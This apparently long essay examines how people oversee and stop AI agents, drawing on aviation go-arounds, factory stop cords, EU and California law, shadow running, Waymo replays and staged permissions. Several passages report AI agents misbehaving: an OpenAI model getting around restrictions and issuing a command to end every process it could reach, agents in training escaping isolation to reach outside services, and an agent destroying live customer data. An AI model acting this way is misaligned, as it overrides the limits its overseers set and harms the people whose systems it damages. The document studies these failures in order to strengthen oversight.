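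After pausing the one run, OpenAI also halted all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further, according to a company statement quoted in Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026). So it was willing to accept a large delay once it understood what had happened, but that doesn't show how willing its staff are to pause when an alert is still ambiguous.

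Half an hour is also far too long for some failures. An agent that can delete a database in nine seconds has to stop before anyone looks at the alert. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes safeguards that the company added after a long-running model took unwanted actions during internal use. One is a monitor that follows the whole course of an agent's work. OpenAI says it can pause a session and alert the user, who may then let the agent continue. With such a monitor, the engineer's agent would have stopped when it reached the live table, and she could have finished repairing the build before looking at the alert. The pause would have delayed the agent's work but kept the customer records intact.

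### False alarms

The main threat to a default pause is a monitor that raises too many false alarms. If each false alarm halts a round-the-clock training run for an hour, one a week takes up 0.6% of the run's time, which few managers would mind. Twenty a week take up 12%, and somebody will then suggest raising the alarm threshold or exempting the most urgent runs. Responders may also learn to declare alerts false without looking, much as users click through approval prompts. Worry about false alarms also led Uber's engineers to suppress emergency braking.

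False alarms are hard to avoid when real emergencies are rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 becomes dangerous, and a monitor catches every dangerous run but also wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000. About ten of every 11 alerts will then be false. By the figures above, pausing at each alert is still right, because about one alert in 11 is real, which is well over one in a hundred. But the people who have to get up at night for the false alerts may disagree.

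OpenAI tries to limit the problem by checking suspicious activity in stages. Simple detectors run all the time and pass possible problems to automated investigators that need more computing power, and only the most severe alerts are expected to lead to a pause. The company estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. In its two August announcements, OpenAI doesn't say how many alerts turn out to be false, although this probably matters more than any other figure for whether the rule will last. It says its current monitor would have raised the alarm before the Hugging Face breach, but it had used hindsight to improve the monitor's ability to recognise that kind of behaviour, so the claim is weak evidence about how well the monitor would detect something new.

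A company can make default pauses less disruptive by having the agent save its work and stop between steps. A false alarm then delays the task, but nobody has to start again. The company can also agree in advance on how many false alarms it will tolerate, and treat any excess as a fault in the monitor that somebody has to repair. Otherwise, a team with a deadline is likely to decide how to handle false alarms, and the quickest way for it to end the interruptions is to switch the pause off.

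## Giving overseers the authority to stop, in practice and in law

A default pause helps when nobody answers an alert. An overseer who does answer must still be willing to stop the agent, and formal permission may not be enough to make her willing. Airline pilots, a well-studied example, rarely abandon a bad landing, even though they are allowed to and their airlines' rules usually require it.

### Why pilots land from unstable approaches

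In a go-around, the crew breaks off a landing and climbs away, usually to try again. Most airlines require one if the approach is "unstable" below a set height, for instance because the aircraft is too fast or too far off its path. About 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews abandon only about 3% of those, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). At those rates, 400 of every 10,000 approaches would be unstable, and crews would continue to land from about 388 of them.

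*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports a survey of 2,340 pilots that tried to explain this. Some pilots had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach in the past five years, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to describe one event or the other.

| Average rating | Pilots describing a go-around | Pilots describing an unstable landing |
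|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable (1 to 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| The company would support a go-around (1 to 6) | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Company pressure to land influenced the decision (1 to 4) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Pressure from peers or the profession influenced it (1 to 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| "We should not have made the decision we did" (1 to 6, paraphrased) | 1.43 | 4.15 |

Fear of the company doesn't seem to be the main reason pilots land from an unstable approach. Only 3% to 7% of pilots, depending on the group, said their company reprimanded people for going around. Those who landed mostly thought they could manage the instability, and they rated their own experience as the strongest influence on the decision. Peer pressure mattered a little more than pressure from the company.

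Random assignment should have made the two groups of pilots similar, but they described different flights. The go-arounds more often involved wind shear, poor visibility or a contaminated runway, so the difference in perceived risk probably reflected, in part, a real difference in danger. Pilots who landed safely may also have played down the danger afterwards. A pilot who doesn't want the trouble of a go-around has a reason to judge the approach manageable. A survey therefore can't fully separate poor judgment from reluctance.

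The pilots who landed tended to regret it, even though they generally described the landing as normal. Regret may not change much if nobody follows it up. Between 43% and 50% of pilots said their company reprimanded people for unstable approaches, which leaves about half who didn't say so. Curtis was too sweeping in a Flight Safety Foundation account of a 2014 preview of the findings, which quotes Curtis as saying that pilots who ignore the policy "get no feedback one way or the other".

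Of the 128 managers in the analysis, 68% did not claim to know how often crews across the industry complied with the rule, and those who guessed put the rate at 20% on average. Few of the managers approached took part, and those who did were probably more interested in the problem than most. Many airlines' monitoring programmes also flag an approach only if it breaks more than one criterion, although their policies usually require a go-around after one. A pilot could reasonably conclude that management doesn't take the written rule very seriously.

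### What happened where employers encouraged stopping

Under a no-fault stop rule, an employer penalises nobody for stopping in good faith, even if the stop proves needless. James Albright, a pilot who writes about flight safety, says most airlines now preach the no-fault go-around. Blajev and Curtis recommend that every airline write down such a policy and make sure managers and crews understand it. The recommendation is sensible, but the survey behind it didn't compare airlines before and after they adopted such a policy. Few pilots reported reprimands for going around, so a no-fault rule alone might not change much in aviation.

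Individual airlines have gone further. In *Reporting and Analyzing Data Equals Positive Safety Outcomes*, Gronlund, who was Porter Airlines' director of flight operations, reports that the airline set out in 2015 to improve its compliance by changing its procedures, monitoring and incentives. This is the company's own account. Slides from the *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* describe another airline that set compliance targets and investigated every unstable approach that pilots continued to landing. Because both airlines changed several things at once, we couldn't tell how much a no-fault rule contributed, even to a large improvement.

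A couple of airlines told Blajev and Curtis that their compliance was close to 100%. If that is true, the usual 3% compliance isn't inevitable. But the airlines spoke off the record, and their figures depend on what they count as unstable.

At Toyota, a worker who notices a problem on the assembly line pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of the work station, and stops only if they haven't solved the problem by then. Most pulls therefore cause little disruption, and the worker doesn't have to decide alone whether the problem justifies a stop. By contrast, at the car plant in Carayon's case study, the right to stop the line existed on paper but not in practice.

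Some before-and-after evidence comes from a California plant that General Motors closed in 1982 and reopened with Toyota two years later. In *How to Change a Culture* (2010), John Shook recounts that the plant went from GM's worst for quality to its best within about a year, with largely the same workers. But Toyota replaced the whole production system, including training and management, so the improvement is weak evidence for the effect of the cord alone. Shook also worked for Toyota on the venture, which may have made his account more favourable.

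Stop-work authority extends the same idea to dangerous jobs. American rules for offshore oil and gas, for example, require companies to let workers stop a task that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Weber and colleagues (2018) studied what helps or hinders people when they try to use this authority, and their title suggests the difficulty: *"We can stop work, but then nothing gets done"*. Such research can identify why people are reluctant to stop work, but not how many accidents a stop-work policy prevents.

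### Making the authority usable

Overseers can use a stop more easily if it causes little disruption and they can reverse it. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, observes that people tend to avoid an emergency stop if it means a major disruption and a slow restart. He proposes a middle option between shutting a system down and letting it run, in which the overseer makes a temporary change and the system then resumes. One of his examples is a truck's automatic braking system, which some drivers switch off when cars cut in ahead of them and then forget to switch on again. A button that suspended the system for a set time would remove the risk of forgetting.

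The engineer at the payments company would benefit from a similar way to pause an agent between steps and later resume from the same point. Her ten-minute check would then delay one job instead of ruining it. The pause should last until she releases it, because a timer that restarted the agent while she was still reading the log would be dangerous. Herrmann's temporary interventions suit a system that is usually safe when it resumes, and the engineer doesn't yet know whether hers is.

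Even when stopping normally causes little disruption, it can go wrong, especially if it comes late. Blajev and Curtis reviewed 64 go-arounds (aborted landings) from published accident and incident reports. Investigators had recorded a delay in deciding in 39% of the high-risk cases but only 8% of the moderate-risk ones. The sample was not random, so the percentages don't apply to go-arounds in general. Still, hesitation plausibly makes stopping more dangerous, as it would when an agent is halfway through rewriting a table. Practice probably matters too, and a short-haul pilot may go around only once or twice a year. Many overseers will likewise have rarely stopped an agent on a live system unless their employer has them rehearse it.

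A written trigger helps because the overseer no longer has to decide under pressure how much evidence is enough. The engineer's team could agree to pause any agent that may be changing a live database until somebody has confirmed the address. Under that rule, recognising the table's name would have been reason enough for her to pause the agent, because she needed only to doubt where it was working. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's evaluation continue in June might also have decided differently if a written rule had required them to pause any run in which isolated agents were communicating.

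Overseers also have to believe that the criteria for intervening are realistic. Pilots who landed from unstable approaches often thought their airline's criteria were unrealistic, and Blajev and Curtis suggest allowing some flexibility, which the crew agrees in advance. If the rule is to go around unless the aircraft has touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway, a crew might agree before descending to allow ten seconds on a long, dry runway but keep to seven on a short, slippery one. Making the exception beforehand is much safer than making it during the landing.

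Routine announcements can keep the decision open. Blajev and Curtis recommend that the pilot who isn't responsible for the decision should announce at fixed points whether the approach is stable. If it isn't, that pilot repeats the call, for instance every 100 feet, until the crew corrects the problem or the pilot calls "go around". Because the pilot speaks on every approach, silence is a warning sign. A display that always shows which database an agent is using would work similarly.

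Herrmann argues that employees often dare to reject an AI system's result only if their organisation backs them. He wants managers to establish who may intervene and under what conditions, and to tell anyone the intervention affects. Employees should record why they stepped in and discuss it with their team, and they need to know that colleagues and superiors will recognise what they did. Even a brief acknowledgement from the engineer's manager after a needless stop might influence her more than another paragraph in the company's policy, because it would show how the company treats people who use their authority.

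These proposals for organisational practice are reasonable things to try, but Herrmann has not tested them. He points out that nobody has yet built a complete interface of the kind he describes, and that rare, unexpected problems are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

Finally, an overseer needs someone to turn to who doesn't share her team's deadline. Among the pilots surveyed, 56% of those describing a go-around recalled someone prompting the crew to make it, while only 13% of those describing an unstable landing recalled a prompt to go around. More serious problems may have led to more prompting, so the figures don't prove that prompting changes decisions. Albright warns that captains sometimes ignore a call to go around, usually when they are much more senior than the person making it. An engineer gains little by reporting a doubt to a safety team if her manager can overrule that team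 to protect the release.

### Whether no-fault rules invite needless stops

Managers who worry that a no-fault rule would bring work to a halt can take some reassurance from aviation. In the threshold model, an overseer who loses nothing from a needless stop should stop an agent at the slightest doubt, but pilots are already rarely reprimanded for go-arounds and still land from nearly all unstable approaches. Stopping remains unattractive for other reasons, such as the extra work and delay, and the same is presumably true for an engineer who wants her agents to finish.

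Extra stops are worthwhile if they cost less than the failures they prevent. Suppose a no-fault rule leads the engineer's team to make ten more needless stops a week, which cost $10,000 at the earlier figure of $1,000 each. If a missed failure costs $99,000, the rule pays for itself by preventing about one more failure every ten weeks. If a failure costs only $5,000, the team would have to prevent two more a week, which is impossible if its agents fail only once a week. The objection is therefore right about low-stakes work, unless stops become cheaper. If each stop cost $100, the team would need to prevent only one more $5,000 failure every five weeks.

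Needless stops can cause danger as well as delay. Blajev and Curtis found about 29 go-arounds per 10,000 approaches in data from almost 500,000 flights. If crews abandoned every unstable approach, the number would rise by 388, to about 417. One in ten go-around reports records a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. If that share applied to all go-arounds, the number of hazardous ones would rise from about 3 to 42 per 10,000 approaches. This estimate combines different sources and is very rough, but it shows why the project wanted to exclude very low-risk approaches from the go-around criteria instead of simply demanding that crews obey them.

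A no-fault rule should protect the person who stops an agent while still letting the company review the stop. Herrmann suggests checking whether interventions were reasonable and changing the system if people keep making the same one. If engineers repeatedly pause agents because the test and live databases have identical table names, renaming the tables would be better than telling the engineers to pause them less often. A review may also reveal that somebody is stopping agents to obstruct a colleague, and a rule that covers only stops made in good faith wouldn't protect that person.

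The company should also review a sample of runs that overseers let continue after a trigger. Otherwise only the people who stop an agent have to explain themselves, even if nobody punishes them. Blajev and Curtis recommend non-punitive follow-up for every unstable approach that continues to landing. They also want airlines to set targets for compliance, which is riskier because an airline can meet a target by counting fewer approaches as unstable. Similarly, a company testing self-driving cars can improve its figures by having drivers take over less often.

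### Outside evaluators

An overseer from outside the company would be further removed from its deadlines. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies and unilaterally committed Anthropic to the idea. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would match the commitment. As of early October, these promises were less than a month old, too recent to judge by their results.

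A promise to admit evaluators doesn't by itself give them the power to stop anything. An evaluator who can only report depends on somebody else to act, and may be no more effective than the OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring. The right to publish without the company's consent would add some pressure, but publication usually comes too late to stop a run already going wrong. The terms of access can also limit what evaluators report. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had agreed beforehand not to cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

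Aviation already lets outsiders order a stop. Air traffic controllers can instruct a crew to abandon a landing and go around, and they don't answer to the airline for its delays. But Blajev and Curtis studied 43 risky go-arounds and attribute the danger in 8 of them to controllers, who in several cases had misjudged the distance to other aircraft. An outside evaluator who knows little about a training run could likewise stop it at a bad moment or for a bad reason.

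A compromise would be to let evaluators trigger a pause that only a named senior executive could lift, after giving written reasons. The company would keep the final decision, but evaluators wouldn't have to persuade a busy team before a run was paused. The written reasons would also give later investigators a record of why someone decided that the run could continue, which they lack in the OpenAI case.

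### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, which develop an AI system or market it under their name, and on deployers, which use it in their work. Its main rules on human oversight apply to systems it classes as high-risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, instead protects certain employees of companies that develop the most powerful models.

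| Provision | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, including by overriding its output and bringing it to a halt in a safe state | Whether the overseer will feel able to use the stop |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support | How much time and protection from blame the overseer needs |
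| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployers must suspend use if they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | Who inside the company makes that judgment |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report certain serious dangers or breaches of the law | Whether an employee is safe from retaliation for stopping a system |

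Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits and remain aware of automation bias. This is useful, but the experiments described earlier suggest that awareness alone doesn't prevent the bias. The requirement that the system stop in a safe state may help more. A stop button that left half of a customer table rewritten would arguably not meet it, so providers have a legal reason to make stops less damaging.

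The word "authority" in Article 26(2) can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, a company complies if its policy says the overseer may stop the system. On the broad reading, an overseer lacks the necessary authority if everyone who stops the system gets into trouble, and lacks the necessary support if her other duties leave no time for checking. The broad reading better fits the rule's purpose, because a permission that nobody dares to use does not reduce risk. But until regulators or courts settle the question, a company under pressure will be tempted to adopt the narrow reading.

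These duties do not apply yet. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one covers AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts.

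Even then, many agents will fall outside the duties. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, because the classification depends largely on the intended use. A general coding agent that speeds up reports for a payments company probably isn't high-risk, even if it can reach the customer database. The engineer could then have no right to training or support under Article 26(2), although her agent can do more damage than some systems the duties cover.

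Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems that are meant to work largely without people. Lawmakers drafted the Act assuming that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment and that each company's role is clear. With agents, one company may supply the model, another may build the agent, and a third may deploy it. The deployer must give an overseer the authority to stop the agent, but may know less than the other two companies about when to stop it.

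In 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published a paper on human oversight of automated decision-making. The paper questions common assumptions, including that a person's involvement is enough to make a system safe. It is guidance and creates no new duties, but it may encourage regulators to ask whether overseers can influence what happens in practice.

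California's law has a narrower purpose. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

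Such protection could help people like the OpenAI employees who warned their superiors. It would do less for the staff who handled the June alert, because an agent misusing an internal service doesn't seem to be a danger on that scale, and stopping a run is different from reporting one. This law doesn't protect the engineer, since a payments company doesn't develop frontier models. For most overseers, a no-fault rule would have to come from their employer or from more general employment law.

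### Whether oversight rules make poor systems acceptable

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), doubts that such duties help at all. After reviewing 41 policies, he argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can adopt a questionable algorithm on the grounds that a person will check its output, then blame that person when something goes wrong. The test driver convicted after the Tempe crash was in a similar position.

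The experiments partly support Green's view of what people can do. Professionals in the European hiring and lending study often overrode the AI system without removing its bias, and participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed only 39% of the silent defects. Fixing 39% is still better than fixing none, so such oversight does harm overall only if it leads a company to take risks it would otherwise have avoided.

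Suppose overseers catch 39% of failures, and having them persuades a company to run twice as many agents. For every 100 failures there would have been without oversight, there are now 200, of which 122 go uncaught. Total harm rises by 22% even though each agent is safer. The break-even point is about 1.6 times as many agents, and it is lower if having overseers also leads the company to use agents for more dangerous work. Green's argument is therefore strongest where a company wouldn't have deployed the system without an overseer.

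Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works, before the public reviews the decision. Like the case for stricter conditions on oversight, this would put the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the system. The two positions differ mainly over how often an organisation could meet that burden. Public review suits a welfare agency better than a company choosing a coding agent, but a regulator or an outside auditor could examine the company's evidence instead.

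For AI agents, the evidence could come from drills on a copy of the real system. The company would plant failures while overseers did their normal work under a realistic deadline, then count the failures they missed and the harmless runs they stopped. Drills share the limits of other planted errors, but the company would learn more from them than from a job description that grants authority to stop. If overseers missed most of the planted failures, the company would have to improve their working conditions or remove the agent's access to anything it could irreversibly damage.

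## Letting a system earn autonomy without leaving errors to run

People who stop an agent at every doubtful moment learn little about what it can do, and their supervision costs money. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times column by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight accounted for 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. The share will differ elsewhere, but a company that never relaxes its supervision may lose most of what it hoped to save.

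Herrmann gives an example of holding back sensibly. An AI system warns that a pump needs replacing, and the plant operator ignores the warning to test it. She has a spare pump ready, so if the pump does fail, the interruption will probably be short. The engineer at the payments company had no comparable backup when she left her agent running. The operator could also check old cases, at no risk, to see whether a less sensitive alarm would have missed any real failures.

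### Comparing an agent's decisions with people's

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refunds and first tests it by shadow running. For a month, the agent only notes whether it would approve each request, while staff decide as usual. Staff shouldn't see the agent's answer before they decide, because people tend to follow a system's advice, and the two would then agree more often than if staff had judged independently.

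| | Staff approve | Staff refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would approve | 880 | 30 |
| Agent would refuse | 20 | 70 |

The agent agrees with staff on 950 of 1,000 requests, or 95%, but an agent that approved everything would have scored 90%. This agent would also have paid 30 of the 100 requests that staff refused. Someone who doesn't know which answer came from the agent should review the 50 disagreements. They should also check a sample of the agreements, because a forged receipt can fool both the staff and the agent.

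The US state of Utah has published figures from a trial similar to shadow running. Since January 2026, an AI system made by Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions, and in the first phase a physician reviews every renewal before it goes out. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026), in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and considered 69% of the referrals appropriate.

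Together, these figures mean physicians agreed with the system in about 85% of all cases. In about 6%, the system would have renewed a prescription when the physician wanted more information first, and in about 9% it was too cautious. The 91% may also make the system look better than it is, because the physicians relied on information the system had gathered. If the system didn't ask about a symptom, the physician might not have known about it.

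Shadow running also misses the effects an agent's decisions would have had on later events. Suppose the refund agent would pay $50 claims for damaged goods without asking for a photograph, and 10 of the month's 1,000 requests are false claims of this kind. The shadow run would put the cost of this weakness at $500. Once the agent's decisions take effect, customers may notice the weakness and tell others. If 100 false claims arrive the next month, it would cost $5,000. More months of shadow running wouldn't reveal this, because no customer would have dealt with the agent.

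In a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) similarly warned that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Each renewal could still look reasonable to the physician reviewing it.

The method is weaker still for jobs with many steps. If the agent and a person disagree about the first step, the person's choice takes effect, and the agent's next proposal starts from a situation it didn't create. To find out how the agent would have finished the job, somebody has to let it continue in a copy of the real system.

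### Replaying what an overseer stopped

Developers of self-driving cars do this after a test driver takes over, by simulating what the car would have done next. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe the method used at Waymo, where they worked:

1. They give the driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data, and simulate how the car would have moved.
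2. They check whether the simulated car would have occupied the same space as another road user, using that road user's recorded movements.
3. If so, they replace the recorded movements with a model of how a person would have tried to avoid the collision.
4. If the two still touch, they count a contact and estimate how severe it would have been.

The third step is necessary because other people reacted to what the test driver did. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the test driver takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, Waymo's car keeps slowing and the recorded car behind appears to run into it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

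Schwall and colleagues applied the method to Waymo's 2019 test drives around Phoenix, Arizona. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. They report 47 contacts in total, including one from a driverless trip. Of these, 29 were simulated, including the most severe. Waymo therefore learned about most of the 47 contacts without anyone waiting to see whether the car would crash, which drivers in Tesla's Project Rodeo reportedly did.

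The simulations have known errors. Each model of a road user produces a single response, whereas real people vary. Suppose the modelled driver always brakes in time, but one real driver in five would be too slow. In 100 such takeovers, the simulation would show no collisions when about 20 should be expected. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that other methods can capture a range of responses, but they chose the simpler method to make the results more transparent. The models are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check them.

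The method can also miss a collision at the second step. If a cyclist swerved because the test driver braked, he swerves in the simulation too, and the simulated car may pass through a space he would otherwise have occupied. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) adds that the simulated car must brake as the real one would.

All these errors grow with time. Waymo simulates only the first few seconds after a takeover. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) limits its predictions to about one second, because other drivers need about that long to react. Schwall and colleagues call their simulations "informative, but not definitive", which seems fair.

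A team could treat a stopped agent in much the same way, by saving its state and letting a copy continue on a test database. This would help the overseer in the earlier example who stopped the ten most suspicious of 300 runs. She couldn't tell where between zero and 3.3% the agent's failure rate would have been without her. If four of the ten fail when replayed, her best estimate of that rate is four in 300, or about 1.3%.

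Agents don't always do the same thing twice, so one replay isn't enough. If 30% of the possible continuations destroy data, a single replay has a 70% chance of missing the danger, while ten replays have about a 3% chance of all missing it. A replay mustn't send real emails or payments, so it leaves out how other people would have responded.

### Widening permission in steps

At some point an agent has to act for real. Under staged permission, a company widens what the agent may do alone in steps, each tied to criteria set beforehand. By contrast, many users of coding agents seem to drift into auto-approval as they gain experience. The online shop might write down these rules before its trial:

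| Stage | What the agent may do alone | Most it can pay out in a day | When it moves up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (shadow running) | $0 | A reviewer finds no mistake in 300 approvals |
| 2 | Pay refunds of up to $50 | $1,000 | A reviewer finds no mistake in 300 randomly chosen payments |
| 3 | Pay refunds of up to $200 | $5,000 | It stays here |

After 300 approvals without a mistake, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 1%. In the shadow-running example, the agent would have paid 30 requests that staff refused, so it would fail at stage 1 unless staff were wrong about all 30.

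The daily limit protects the shop even if the trial was misleading. Suppose the agent makes 20 refunds of $50 a day, staff check five of them each evening, and the agent begins paying four false claims a day. Staff have a 72% chance of finding one on the first evening and a 92% chance of finding one by the second, when the shop has lost $400. If all 20 refunds were false, staff would find out on the first evening, after the shop had lost $1,000. At five checks a day, however, the agent needs 60 days to reach stage 3.

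A person should keep approving rare actions that could do severe harm at every stage, even if the agent has a clean record. Suppose one request in 1,000 involves sending a refund to a new bank account, which a thief could exploit. There is a 74% chance that 300 requests include none of these, so a clean record would be almost no evidence of how the agent handles them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes something similar for a trading agent, which might earn permission to trade a few easily sold assets in small amounts but still not be allowed to trade with borrowed money or transfer funds.

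That proposal also warns against reducing an agent's record to one trust score. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) uses such a score, calculated as 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk, with each measured from 0 to 1. An agent with perfect trust and stability gets 0.6 even at maximum risk, while one rated 0.6 on both gets only 0.48 at zero risk. A good record can therefore outweigh the danger of what the agent is about to do, which treating the two separately should prevent.

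The agent should return to an earlier stage automatically, because a manager who has to order the return may hesitate to disrupt the work. One severe failure should trigger the return, but the shop should tolerate a few small errors. If any mistake sent the agent back, an agent that errs on average once in 200 refunds would have a 78% chance of going back within 300 refunds. If only a fourth mistake sent it back, the chance would be about 7%.

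A model update should also send the agent back to an earlier stage, since its record belongs to the old version. TechTarget quotes the health-policy scholar Michelle Mello warning that vendors may change a tool significantly after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. *Soei* (2026) proposes automatically demoting a coding agent if an upgrade makes its results worse on replayed tests. The shop could run the new version on last month's 1,000 requests instead of waiting another month to repeat stage 1.

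A good record on easy tasks doesn't carry over to harder ones, partly because harder tasks tend to be longer. If each step has a 0.1% chance of ruining the job, a ten-step job fails 1% of the time and a 200-step job 18% of the time. The individual steps may be harder as well. The shop should therefore keep separate records for different kinds of refund.

A system needs a separate track record for each task, even when the tasks are similarly difficult. Before the Utah pilot, Doctronic told regulators that its system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Physicians later agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended. The figures measure different things, so they don't show that renewals are harder, but the first was a poor predictor of the second.

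### Which published rules anyone has tested

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 specify levels of autonomy, and some include rules for moving between them. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), one of the more detailed, describes a system in which an agent earns autonomy separately for each skill. The agent moves up a level if people have to correct few of its outputs, the share they correct is smaller than it was three evaluation periods earlier, and a person authorises the move. It moves down automatically if the correction rate rises too far.

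Taken literally, the second condition would block an agent that never needed correcting, because its correction rate couldn't fall. Weber and Taneja acknowledge a more serious weakness, which is that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. They recommend planting occasional errors to find out. Their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per experimental condition and had an AI model score the answers. It didn't test whether the promotion rule keeps unreliable agents from gaining autonomy.

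*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* tested a rule for moving agents up and down six levels, but only in simulation, and the levels carried no actual permissions. No one seems to have published a comparison of live agents given permissions in stages with similar agents managed in some other way.

Utah's pilot is the closest thing to a real-world test of this approach. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. Both Nonalgorithmic and Becker's Hospital Review describe these thresholds as numbers of reviews, and neither mentions a required level of agreement with physicians. If the thresholds depend only on the number of reviews, the system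 could gain autonomy however often physicians disagreed with it.

The results so far don't show whether the stages work. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made between January and September. Doctronic claims 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events, but those are its own figures. To learn whether staged review makes renewals safer, researchers would need to follow patients for longer and compare them with similar patients who renewed in the usual way.

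### Who decides when to stop

The person who must show that a system works should not decide whether to stop it. Doctronic employs the physicians who review requests in the Utah pilot, and it charges $4 for each renewal. The physicians may well be conscientious, but their employer needs the system to pass. The engineer at the payments company had a similar conflict of roles.

Utah moved in this direction in October 2026, when it announced three further health pilots. The companies need regulators' written consent before each later phase, according to *L'Utah va devenir le premier État à autoriser l'IA* (2026). Fox 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that independent evaluators will assess whether products meet the state's requirements. None of the pilots had started when the state announced them, so it is too early to tell whether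 this helps.

An overseer with no stake in the trial might stop the agent too readily, and the team would learn nothing. Replays reduce this problem because the team can still find out how a stopped run would have ended. The team and the overseer can also agree beforehand on harmless oddities to leave alone, such as an unusually long route to a correct answer on a test copy. A small team without a spare person could have two engineers oversee each other's agents. They would probably still share a deadline, so this is a weaker safeguard than an overseer from another team.

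### How OpenAI withdrew and restored access

In July 2026, OpenAI said it had withdrawn a model built for long tasks from internal use after the model got around restrictions to finish its work. The company could withdraw it early because only a limited group had access and their use was being monitored. OpenAI then built new tests from the failures, trained the model to follow instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that can pause a session.

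Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were all low severity. The announcement doesn't give the number of cases, the share caught or any threshold the safeguards had to meet.

This is weak evidence about new kinds of failure, because OpenAI had used the same incidents to design the safeguards. The severity ratings may also be unreliable. In one case the safeguards missed, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it was allowed to end in its working environment, but the command timed out. If the case was rated less severe because of the timeout, the safeguards looked better by luck.

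The monitor also leaves a conflict of roles unresolved, because the user who decides whether an alarm was false is probably the person who wants the job finished.

OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. The Hugging Face breach that same month came from evaluations that ran without OpenAI's usual monitoring, so it didn't test the new monitor. But it shows that restoring access carefully for one use of a model offers little protection if other uses follow looser rules.

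OpenAI halted training of its most capable models after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot in September. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026).

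The second restoration was better in two ways. OpenAI had AI agents search for new ways out of the training environment, which is a harder test than replaying old failures. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a connection. OpenAI also cut off internet access during training, which limits the possible damage much as a daily cap on refunds does.

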